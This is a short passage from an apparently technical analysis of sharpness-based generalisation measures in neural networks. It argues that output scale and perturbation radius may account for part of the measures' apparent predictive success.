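The choice of radius may have a similar effect. Noise large enough to reverse the lead on a training image raises the loss by about 5 in the original network and by about 10 in the network with doubled outputs, so larger-radius sharpness also tends to grow with the outputs. By contrast, curvature at the minimum shrinks. For proportional changes in the lead, the curvature of the loss on a correctly classified image falls from about 0.17 at a lead of 5 to about 0.005 at a lead of 10. Some of the improvement from 49.5% to 3.4% may therefore come from measuring the scale of the outputs, since larger outputs would raise the gap in loss in any case.

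Repeating the analysis with the gap in error rates, or normalising the outputs as Andriushchenko and colleagues did, would show how much of the success remains. Output size cannot fully explain the results even when the gap is in loss, since function norm alone ordered 29% of the pairs wrongly in WideResNets without batch normalisation.
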